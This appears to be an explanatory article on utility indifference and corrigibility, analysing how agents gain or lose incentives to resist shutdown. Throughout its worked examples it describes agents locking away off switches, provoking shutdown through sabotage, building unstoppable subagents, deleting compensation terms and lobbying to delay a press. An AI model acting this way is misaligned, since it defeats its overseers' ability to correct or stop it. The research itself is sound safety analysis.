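# Utility indifference and path-specific objectives in trained agents

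## Why a goal-directed agent has a stake in its off switch

Utility indifference and path-specific objectives are two methods for designing agents that gain nothing by interfering with the people who supervise them. An agent is any program or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, and it may achieve still more if it can influence what people want from it. Utility indifference removes the gain from interfering by changing the formula for the goal so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone shuts it down. A path-specific objective removes it by not scoring some effects of an action, such as every effect that occurs through the off switch. Both methods belong to the study of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction, including shutdown.

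Both methods are easiest to describe for an agent that scores actions with a known formula and picks the highest-scoring one. But most agents today are trained, and the effect of either method on them is much less settled.

### Reward, return and critic

Suppose a household robot's job is to bring coffee from the kitchen. Decision theory describes its goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, such as 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. The robot cannot be sure which outcome an action will lead to, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. If the route through the hall succeeds nine times in ten and the route through the garden seven times in ten, their expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and a robot that maximises expected utility takes the hall.

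Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, builds the same idea out of smaller pieces. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. At each step it receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects from some moment on, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

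The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an example that fits the robot well. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so hurrying is slightly better. Murphy notes that picking the policy with the highest expected return is one case of maximising expected utility.

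The robot cannot know its return in advance, so many training methods also fit a critic, a learned function that estimates the return to be expected from a situation or an action. The critic's estimates then guide changes to the policy. A critic need not wait for the coffee to arrive before it improves. In bootstrapping, the training procedure moves the critic towards the next reward plus the critic's own estimate of what follows:

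V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the current situation, r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next situation, and η is the size of the correction. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 for the hall and 0.8 for the kitchen doorway, and the robot walks from the hall to the doorway and gets no reward on the way. The target is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. With η at 0.1, the estimate for the hall rises from 0.5 to about 0.53.

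If there is an off switch in the hall, each time someone presses it the episode ends with no coffee and no further reward, so the target for that step is 0 and the critic's estimate for the hall drops. After enough episodes, the critic's estimates are lower wherever a press is likely. If the robot has also come across actions that keep people from the switch, training on those estimates will favour those actions.

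An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody builds in a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) trace self-preservation to the pursuit of goals as such, quoting their co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot is certain that its plan has some positive value, and that the human will let it go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the plan's merits. Asking first is worth p times that value, while going ahead without asking is worth all of it, so the robot gains by disabling the switch unless p is exactly 1. Their remedy is a robot that is unsure what its plan is worth to the human and treats a press of the switch as evidence that the plan is bad. That robot does better with a working switch, provided the human's judgement is good enough. They give the example of a toddler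 being driven to preschool by a self-driving car as a case where the human should not be shown an off switch.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent won't necessarily resist shutdown just because survival is useful to it, because it may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, that can outweigh the usefulness of staying on.

### The shutdown problem

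Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem in *Corrigibility*, and later work uses their formulation. They chose shutdown, a crude kind of correction, because it is simple enough to specify completely. They did not expect real agents to have literal buttons. Simple programs stop on command, so the problem arises only with an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, guarding the button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building new machines that have no button.

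One could penalise the agent for behaviour such as deceiving its programmers. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because the agent would still gain from deception, so a penalty would only lead it to search for ways to influence them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They argue that nobody should build a system that runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its goal is enough. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction while it learns what satisfies them. If it found that drugs do, it would resist its programmers' attempts to switch it off, because the mistake lies in their method for learning the goal and the agent has no doubts about that method. This conflicts with the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the disagreement is over whether designers can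 make the agent uncertain about the right things.

What Soares and colleagues want is an agent for which the incentive never arises. They ask for a utility function U that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents only if they obey shutdown commands too. (A subagent is a program or machine that an agent builds or sets to work, including its own successor.)
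5. In every other respect it pursues its normal goal.

They knew of no function that met all five.

In their model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, then makes an observation, o, that tells it whether the programmers have pressed the button (Press or not-Press). It then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The chance of each observation depends on a₁, so the agent can manipulate the outcome by choosing a first action that makes a press more or less likely. The agent reasons backwards. For every combination of a₁ and o, it finds the a₂ with the highest utility U(a₁, o, a₂). It then chooses the a₁ with the highest expected utility, given those later choices.

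The programmers supply two utility functions for U. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong, which is why there is a button. The shutdown utility, U_S, favours shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume that someone can write U_S, though they call this assumption unrealistic. For instance, a robot halfway through putting up a building might endanger bystanders if it let go of all its heavy machinery as soon as the button was pressed.

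### Why a simple switch fails

The most direct way to combine the two is to let U equal U_N after not-Press and U_S after Press. Let U_S equal a constant c_high if the agent shuts down and a smaller constant c_low if it does not. With any such pair, the agent shuts down once someone has pressed the button, so the first desideratum holds. On its own, U_S represents the same preferences for any c_high greater than c_low. In the combined function, however, the size of c_high matters a great deal, because at the first step the agent compares it with the utility it could get under U_N.

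Let the robot's U_N be the number of cups it delivers in a day, and give it three possible first actions. If it works normally, it delivers 10 cups if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. If it first locks the button in a cupboard, it has time to deliver only 9 cups, but the chance of a press falls to 0.1. If it first pours coffee on the carpet, it also has time for only 9 cups, and its owner presses the button with probability 0.9. The expected utility of each action is the chance of not-Press times those cups, plus the chance of Press times c_high.

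| First action | Cups if not-Press | Chance of Press | Expected utility at c_high = 0 | At c_high = 10 | At c_high = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Lock the button away | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Spill coffee on the carpet | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The robot locks the button away if it gets no reward for being shut down, and ruins the carpet to get itself switched off if the reward is 20. It gets on with making the coffee only when the reward is 10.

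Soares and colleagues prove both failures in general. Their Theorem 1 covers any action that scores lower than the default under U_N and makes a press less likely. The agent prefers such an action to the default if c_high is below a threshold. That threshold is the action's value under not-Press, minus the loss in U_N times the default chance of not-Press, divided by the amount by which the action raises that chance. For the robot this is 9 − (1 × 0.5)/0.4, or 7.75. Theorem 2 covers lower-scoring actions that make a press more likely, which the agent prefers if c_high is above a second threshold. For the robot this is 9 + (1 × 0.5)/0.4, or 10.25. The robot works normally when c_high is between 7.75 and 10.25.

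That range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses a tenth of a cup by locking the cupboard or spilling the coffee, the safe range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. A clever agent will presumably find ways to interfere that lose it little, so the programmers have to set c_high ever closer to the exact value of carrying on.

Setting the payoff for shutdown too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because the agent would then prefer to be shut down. If it cannot reach the button itself, it has to get a person to press it, and the surest way to do that is to behave badly, since the button is there to stop bad behaviour.

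*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer of the 2015 paper, uses casino bets to show that this pattern is not specific to shutdown. A gambler has a reason to give up money for better odds only when the outcomes pay different amounts. For example, a coin flip between $100 and $10 is worth $55 on average. The gambler should accept a cut in the big prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to 75%, because the bet is then worth $70. But if both sides of the coin pay $100, there is nothing to gain from changing the odds, and accepting a $10 cut to the tails prize to raise the chance of heads to 75% would lower the average to $97.50.

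The theorems' description of manipulation includes some harmless actions and leaves out many manipulative ones. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the off switch. This fits the description but is harmless. Some manipulative actions don't fit it because the agent gives up nothing to take them.

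One fix in the coffee example is to set c_high to 10, the most that U_N can yield if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues give this as the right choice for their simplest case. Even in that case it leaves a tie, because a robot that could make the press certain would expect 10 from doing so, the same as from working normally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar criticism of the 2015 results, which at best leave a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

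A larger difficulty is that the right payoff for a press changes while the agent is running. Suppose the owner buys a better machine and the robot can now deliver 20 cups a day, with c_high still at 10. Working normally has an expected utility of 15, while locking the button away, which again means one cup fewer, has 18.1. If instead the machine breaks and the robot can deliver only 2 cups, working normally has an expected utility of 6 and spilling the coffee has 9.1. The robot was indifferent before, but now it does better by locking the button away or by sabotaging its own work, depending on the machine, even though its utility function hasn't changed. Utility indifference replaces the fixed payoff with a compensating term, an amount added to utility after a press so that expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed.

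### Written goals and trained goals

This arithmetic assumes a robot that has U as a formula and computes which action maximises it. With a trained robot, however, the designer writes a reward that changes the policy during training. The finished policy then runs without the reward and may contain nothing that matches it.

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent trained to reach a coin that is always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent may still avoid obstacles skilfully but go to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to that spot earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not determine which goal the agent would learn. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give further examples from several kinds of deep learning system and stress that this can happen even when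 the designer's specification is correct. The same ambiguity arises with an off switch. A robot that never touches the switch in training may have learned to be indifferent to it, or may only have learned that it cannot lock the switch away in the training kitchen's cupboards.

A proof about a utility function applies to an agent that actually maximises that function, so a designer who writes the agent's goal explicitly can check on paper whether the incentive is gone. The designer of a trained agent can change only the rewards and estimates that shape its policy, and must test whether the policy is indifferent and remains so in situations that training did not include.

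## Utility indifference as a written formula

The compensating term goes back to a thought experiment in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Nobody fully understands an AI's motives, and a person stands ready to blow it up at the first hint of defection. An AI that meant to defect would first take control of the detonator or the person holding it. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to seize control, because a plan that ignores the detonator has fewer steps that can go wrong. Its programmers could set the two values equal by hand only if they knew how much the AI valued defection, and if they knew that, they could set that value to zero instead. Armstrong wanted a correction that works even if the AI's utility function is too complicated for anyone to understand.

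He builds the correction around a chance event X that almost certainly sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and leaves them alone if it comes out as 0. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E₁ be the worlds in this group where X comes out as 1 and E₀ the worlds where it comes out as 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two sets, weighted by probability. The AI keeps its original utility u in E₀, while in E₁ its utility becomes

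v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose the worlds in E₁ average 2 and those in E₀ average 50. Every world in E₁ then gains 48, which brings their average to 50. The differences among the worlds in E₁ stay the same, so the AI still prefers some of them to others, but it no longer gains or loses from a change in the chance of an explosion. Armstrong proves that before X happens, an AI that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1.

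He recommends a quantum measurement for X, since its probability stays constant. If the AI could work out that one outcome was impossible, the formula would require averaging over an empty set, which means dividing zero by zero. An AI that rewrites itself would probably keep the correction, which changes nothing when applied a second time, but he warns that this is not automatic. The AI might also undermine the correction's purpose in other ways, such as by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

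### The compensating term

A shutdown button differs from a quantum measurement because people decide whether to press it, and they decide partly on the basis of what the agent does. Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, therefore let the size of the correction depend on the agent's first action, a₁:

U = U_N after not-Press

U = U_S + f(a₁) after Press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not-Press; a₁] − E[U_S | Press; a₁]

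The term E[U_N | not-Press; a₁] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a₁ and nobody then presses the button. In f, it is a bonus that makes up for the normal utility the agent loses if the button is pressed. This removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The subtracted term is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down, and it removes the reason to cause a press.

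In the coffee example, a payoff of 20 for shutting down led the robot to ruin the carpet. With the compensating term, the same payoff does no harm:

| First action | Chance of Press | Bonus | Penalty | f(a₁) | Utility after Press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lock the button away | 0.1 | 9 | 20 | −11 | 9 | 9 |
| Spill coffee on the carpet | 0.9 | 9 | 20 | −11 | 9 | 9 |

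The robot now gets the same utility with or without a press, so the chance of a press no longer affects the calculation. If the owner buys the machine that can make 20 cups, the last column becomes 20, 19 and 19. If the machine breaks and the robot can make only 2 cups, the column becomes 2, 1 and 1. The robot works normally in each case, and nobody has to reset a payoff.

To calculate f, one has to know which second action the agent will take after a press. The agent picks that action by maximising U, which contains f, but this does not make the definition circular. The agent has already taken a₁ by then, and f depends only on a₁, so f adds the same number to every option and does not change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks whatever maximises U_S alone, so one can work out that action first and then calculate f.

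This is also the proof of Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues, which states that after a press the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_S. Theorem 4 concerns the first action, a₁. If nobody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | not-Press; a₁]. If somebody does, it is E[U_S | Press; a₁] plus f(a₁), and the U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | not-Press; a₁] again. The agent therefore ranks first actions by that quantity alone and will not give up any of it to make a press more or less likely.

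Theorem 5 follows directly. An agent that ranks its actions by how well they would turn out if nobody pressed the button behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser convinced that nobody will. It may correctly predict the press, but the prediction doesn't affect what it does. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour effective disbelief and illustrate it with a coin. An agent that receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads looks certain of tails to an observer, because it will bet on tails at any odds, knowing that losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

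### More than one decision before the press

An agent with many decisions to make needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that could come before a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a version for this setting. Their agent pursues one reward up to some moment and another afterwards, and just after the change it receives a single corrective reward. With R_N for the normal reward and R_S for the one that replaces it, this is

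C = V*(R_N, h) − V(R_S, π, h)

Here h is the history up to just after the change, V*(R_N, h) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve under R_N from that point, and V(R_S, π, h) is the return the agent expects under R_S with its own policy π. Before the change, the agent expects its R_S return plus C. The R_S terms cancel, leaving V*(R_N, h), so the agent prepares for a future under R_N. Once it has received C, it can no longer change that amount, so it pursues R_S.

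Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert venue and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the guests are old enough to drink, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. At the door, the robot loses 1 for asking to see an ID. Humans check one guest in a hundred, and the robot also loses 1 if the check shows that it judged wrongly. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Its expected reward over the evening is about 0.50 per guest if it goes by looks at the door and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels the reward it expects from the bar. The expected penalty per guest is then 1/300 for going by looks and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband, so the robot goes by looks, and later it serves whoever has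 a wristband.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the calculation must use the agent's model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The terms have to cancel in the agent's own expectations, so a more accurate figure from the designers would leave a difference that the agent could exploit. (Errors in a learned estimate of the compensation cause the same problem in a trained agent.) They also warn that C is unstable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest making the penalty slightly smaller, so that what happens after the change still matters a little to the agent.

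### Subagents that nobody can stop

Soares and colleagues show that their formula fails the fourth desideratum, that the agent should build only subagents that obey shutdown commands. Suppose an agent is about to write the software that will run all the heavy machinery on a building site. It can leave out a stop function or include one, which takes a little time and lowers the project's value under U_N from 100 to 99. If someone presses the button, U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep going and 0 if they stop safely.

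With the stop function, f is 99 − 0, or 99, and the agent's utility after a press is 99. Without it, f is 100 + 1,000, or 1,100, and utility after a press is −1,000 + 1,100, or 100. The agent therefore leaves the stop function out, even if it is almost sure that someone will press the button. The damage lowers U_S by 1,000 but raises f by the same amount, so it doesn't change the agent's utility. Theorem 6 gives the general result that the agent will take an action that is even slightly better under U_N, however much worse it is under U_S.

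The Arbital page *Utility indifference* attributes a more general objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper. They blame the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. An agent that makes a series of decisions has to recalculate its compensation as it goes. If its present utility function ignores those later recalculations, the agent will disapprove of its own future decisions. If the function includes them, anything that would make a shutdown go badly also raises the compensation. On this argument, an agent that can rewrite itself will not keep its shutdown code.

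Soares and colleagues think this failure is harder to repair than the others because the fourth desideratum conflicts with the fifth, which requires the agent to pursue its normal goal in every other respect. A pure U_N-maximiser would leave out the stop function, so an agent that behaves exactly like one before the press must leave it out too. Someone has to decide how much of the normal goal the agent should give up to stay stoppable. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs", since such an agent might devote a great deal of effort to repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

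Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list other things that an indifferent agent has no reason to do. These include maintaining equipment that it would use only to shut down and making sure that it receives the right instruction. The agent also gains nothing by telling people what it is doing, although a person who does not know may never ask it to stop.

### The coin and the arm

Theorem 4 rules out giving up utility to change the chance of a press, but the agent can also change which worlds contain a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets 10 under U_N if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent ranks actions by E[U_N | not-Press; a₁], and once the arm is in place,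 the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The expected utility is therefore 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The arm does not affect the coin. When it lands tails, the agent shuts down and receives compensation of 10 for a win it never had a chance of. The rarer the good outcome, the more the agent gains from this trick, so it may take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after all but the best results. An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people press the button for it. Conversely, if people tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change that tendency. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of a theory of choice that values an action for what it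 indicates as well as for what it causes.

The problem comes from conditioning on the button, and it also appears in formulas without a compensating term. Arbital describes an agent that gives U_N a fixed weight of 0.75 and U_S 0.25 until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then never hits in worlds where the button isn't pressed, and because those worlds carry three quarters of the weight, the agent acts as though it had cut the risk from 99% to 25%. It could make a lottery ticket seem more likely to win in the same way.

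One refinement sets the weights to the true chance of a press, given the action the agent chooses. But there may then be no stable choice. If the agent starts from a 10% chance of a press, it plans to press the button when the asteroid hits. This plan makes a press 99% likely. With that weight the opposite plan looks better, which makes a press unlikely again, and the cycle repeats. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, and later designs use an intervention, do(Press), to cut the link between the button and its causes.

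### When to calculate the compensation

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests an indifferent agent on a small game in which the agent may have been given the wrong reward function. One course of action is worth 2 to the human in half of all games and −50 in the other half. The agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward, which makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. In 5% of games, it therefore takes the harmful course whatever the human tells it. This lowers the human's average outcome by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative. Adding a shutdown button that the agent's code forces it to obey raises the average to 0.9. But if the agent can take a route that keeps it out of the button's reach, the faulty agent takes that route, and the average is negative again.

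Carey then adds compensation for shutting down. The agent calculates it on reaching the place where the human can use the button, and the amount equals the utility it would expect from there if it continued. The agent goes to the button and lets the human shut it down if a detour around that place would reduce its utility even trivially, but it always takes the detour if doing so would add a trivial amount. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, since an agent might find another use for the parts or computing power that go into the button.

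The 2015 formula has the same weakness, because f(a₁) compensates the agent only for what it could expect after it has taken a₁. Suppose the coffee robot can take the button apart and use its wiring to speed up the coffee machine. It will then make 10.1 cups instead of 10 and will never be shut down. The robot has no incentive to avoid shutdown, but it takes the button apart for the extra 0.1 cups because it places no value on keeping the button working.

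One could calculate the compensation earlier, so that shutting down gives the agent as much utility as avoiding the button altogether. Carey objects that the agent is then exactly indifferent, so nothing determines what it does. If it breaks ties by deferring to the human, it will defer every time it could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unsolved.

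### Holtman's design

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, moves the calculation to the moment just after the press. Let x be the state of the world at that moment. The correction is

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

where V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward would collect from x onwards, and V_S(x) is what an agent with the shutdown reward would collect. Neither term is conditional on whether anyone presses the button. Holtman shows why this matters in a simulated factory that earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public presses a button and petrol cars begin to cost it 2 each. In any step the factory's agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its capacity on lobbying for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies to delay the press. With the new f, it builds petrol cars for six steps,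 accepts the press and switches to electric cars, at every level of lobbying power that Holtman reports for it.

The 2015 formula did worse in the same factory. The simulated agent can predict the press with certainty, so it has to calculate what it would earn in a world with zero probability. This leads to the division by zero that Armstrong had warned about in 2010. When Holtman arbitrarily set the undefined values to zero, the agent lobbied. He then tried a version without the conditions that still calculated the compensation from the step before the press. If the agent had lobbied during that step, the formula counted its nine petrol cars at +2 each in the bonus and at −2 each in the penalty, a difference of 36 in its favour. Since later rewards count for less, an agent with enough lobbying power pushed for an earlier press to collect the 36 sooner.

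The later calculation also changes the coin example. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has already landed tails, so V_N(x) is 0 and the agent receives nothing for the heads it missed. Building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Holtman found the same effect in simulations where he offered the agent a bet that would either double its output for one step or reduce it to zero, with an arm that would press the button after a loss. Under the 2015 formula, the agent took the bet at every chance of winning he tried, down to 30%. Under his own formula, it refused below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted above. It still built the arm when it bet, because doing so didn't reduce its reward.

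Holtman also disputes part of the 2015 result on shutdown code. Soares and colleagues used a model in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman makes the reward function part of the simulated world, where the agent can rewrite it. He proves that, as long as the shutdown button could be pressed, his agent has an incentive to preserve even the shutdown part of that function. The penalty V_S(x) is what an agent with an intact shutdown reward would collect, so an agent that had corrupted its own would collect less without reducing the penalty. This answers Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's objection as it applies to the agent's own code.

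The agent has no reason, however, to avoid building a machine that nobody can stop, since the machine would spoil the result for an intact agent as well, and the loss cancels as before. In the simulation, the agent was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable second assembly line of the same cost. To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward whenever V_S falls below a minimum level. The agent then built the stoppable line, and gave up one car to protect equipment that it would need after the press. The penalty applies only to harm that the shutdown reward measures. A subagent that makes petrol engines does not trigger it, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents that they can redirect, but he does not prove it.

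His proof that the agent is corrigible rests on several assumptions:

- The agent can always act optimally without losing its reward function. When someone offered the simulated agent six extra cars to delete its correction, it accepted, and then lobbied to delay the press.
- The world reacts in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. Without this assumption, the agent can gain by building a device that wrecks electric car production only if it detects an agent with the shutdown reward alone. The device never goes off in reality, but it does go off in the calculation of V_S(x), where it reduces the penalty. A more complicated version of f removes this loophole.
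- Pressing or disabling the button uses up resources that the agent could have spent on its normal goal. If tampering increases car production by 1%, the agent tampers.

The last assumption is Carey's detour again. Holtman treats it as an engineering problem and suggests having a remote centre keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, so that people "press the button" by stopping the messages. The agent would need great resources to forge them. His design also makes the agent plan badly for a press it can foresee. In one run, the agent paid to upgrade petrol car production in the last step before the press and never used the upgrade.

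Holtman concludes that he has answered the main questions left open in 2015, but he notes in the second version of the paper that an agent can meet every desideratum and still do some lobbying for other reasons. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still uses *Corrigibility* as its reference and describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses no penalty term. The agent can freely refuse any shutdown or change of goal. Designers set the reward for each action to the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts. The coffee robot would get 10 + δ for working normally and accepting shutdown, 10 for working normally and refusing, and 9 + δ for locking the button away. With δ below 1, working normally and accepting earns the most. The agent must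 care only about the reward for its current action. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage ways of blocking an update that lose no value under the original goal, so it too needs tampering to lose at least a little.

### Indifference and sensible bets

All of these designs try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown and sensible about everything else. A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, uses two conditions to argue that no agent can be both in every situation. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Under "weak indifference", if one action is better than another both given that the event happens and given that it does not, the agent prefers that action, however it affects the chance of the event.

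In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier will try to persuade the king he visits to surrender, so the country he goes to will probably lose. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against his hosts.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
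|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting makes the agent prefer a bet on Southland, 0.8 against 0.1. Weak indifference then makes it prefer sending that bet to Southland, since this saves the fee whoever wins. With the courier in Southland, sane betting makes the agent prefer a bet on Northland, and weak indifference makes it prefer sending that bet to Northland, which is where the argument began, so its preferences are circular. The same construction works for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

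The 2015 agent avoids the circle by making bad bets. If a Northland victory stands for not-Press, the agent ranks the four actions by the third column alone. It sends a bet on Northland to Northland, which has an expected value of 0.1 under the true probabilities. Changing the bet would have raised that to 0.8. The post's own example is a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. If the 2015 agent wants paperclips, it accepts this bet even when a press is very likely and the bet has no influence on the button.

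The proof is sound, but it concerns the agent's ranking of all four actions and does not show that the agent is always unable to choose. One reply suggests tossing a coin between the two actions worth 0.8. This gives 0.8 whichever country wins, and by the figures in the table no other option or mixture does better in both cases or at the same even odds. An agent could therefore make a choice that violates neither condition, although its preferences among the original four actions would still be circular.

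Other commenters question whether anyone should want both conditions. One describes an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a press is close to zero in both cases and the virus works sooner, sane betting favours the virus, because the condition depends only on the probability of a press and not on how the agent brought that probability about. Another commenter does not want an agent with a shutdown button to plan for its own success after a press. A third doubts the indifference condition, since a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. The post's author grants that neither condition fully settles what corrigibility requires, and concludes only that a designer should know in advance which one an agent will violate and limit the violation.

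### Whether indifference treats a symptom

A commenter on Arbital's page objects to the whole approach. The commenter argues that the reason to study corrigibility was the intuition that it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility in the agent, which nobody yet knows how to model. On this view, utility indifference does not supply that humility and only treats some symptoms of its absence. The commenter thinks it would be more natural to develop a principled treatment of the agent's uncertainty about values, or to have the agent adopt its users' preferences about whether it should shut down.

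The objection describes the method correctly. The coffee robot with a compensating term has learned nothing about why its owner might want to stop it, and it would take the button apart if that gained it even a tenth of a cup of coffee. Thorstad points to another limitation when he drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. An indifferent agent that discovers such a danger has no motive to report it unless U_N already provides one.

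But treating symptoms can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. The faulty agent in Carey's game is also uncertain about human values, but not about the part of its reward function that is wrong. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for occasions when other safeguards have failed, and should depend on one small module that people can check, whatever mistakes the rest of the system contains. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly argue for indifference because designers can add it to a reward function they do not fully understand. Neither argument shows that the existing formulas are good enough, but both give a reason to want a method that does not depend on the agent being uncertain about the right things.

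*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several separate utilities instead of balancing two. The agent pursues its task only among the policies that do best on the higher-ranked safety utilities. One of these concerns whether people can still reach the switch. Such an agent would write the stop function for the building site and accept 99 instead of 100. It would also accept 1 instead of 100, so the people who write the safety utilities must ensure that an agent can fully satisfy them. Otherwise it could keep checking its off switch forever, as Soares and colleagues feared.

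## Causal diagrams and indifference by intervention

The agent described by Soares and colleagues builds an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button after a losing coin toss, because its formula conditions on the button. Intervening on the button avoids this. The calculation sets the button to not-Press in a model of cause and effect, and leaves the coin and everything else that comes before the button unchanged. The designer therefore needs such a model.

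### Drawing a decision as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect that marks which nodes are the agent's decisions and which are its utilities. Most arrows run from a cause to its effect, but an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out, from only a system's objective and surroundings, what it has reason to influence.

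Each ordinary node in the graph has a function that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it and its own random input. A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone, so it changes the effects of X but not its causes. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause rain, even though a low reading is a sign of it.

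Carey and Everitt draw the shutdown case as a chain:

a₁ → Press → a₂ → shutdown → utility

The agent's first action affects whether someone presses the button. The agent then sees whether the button was pressed and takes its second action, which affects whether it shuts down. Other arrows can bypass the button, such as one from the first action directly to the number of cups of coffee. Carey and Everitt separate the second action from the shutdown because an agent may decide to stop but fail to do so, for instance if it has already built machines that nobody can stop. A person may also shut the agent down regardless of what it decides.

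### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. For the exact definition, let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose the action d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would follow if the agent acted as it actually does, but X took the value X_d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d makes

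E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

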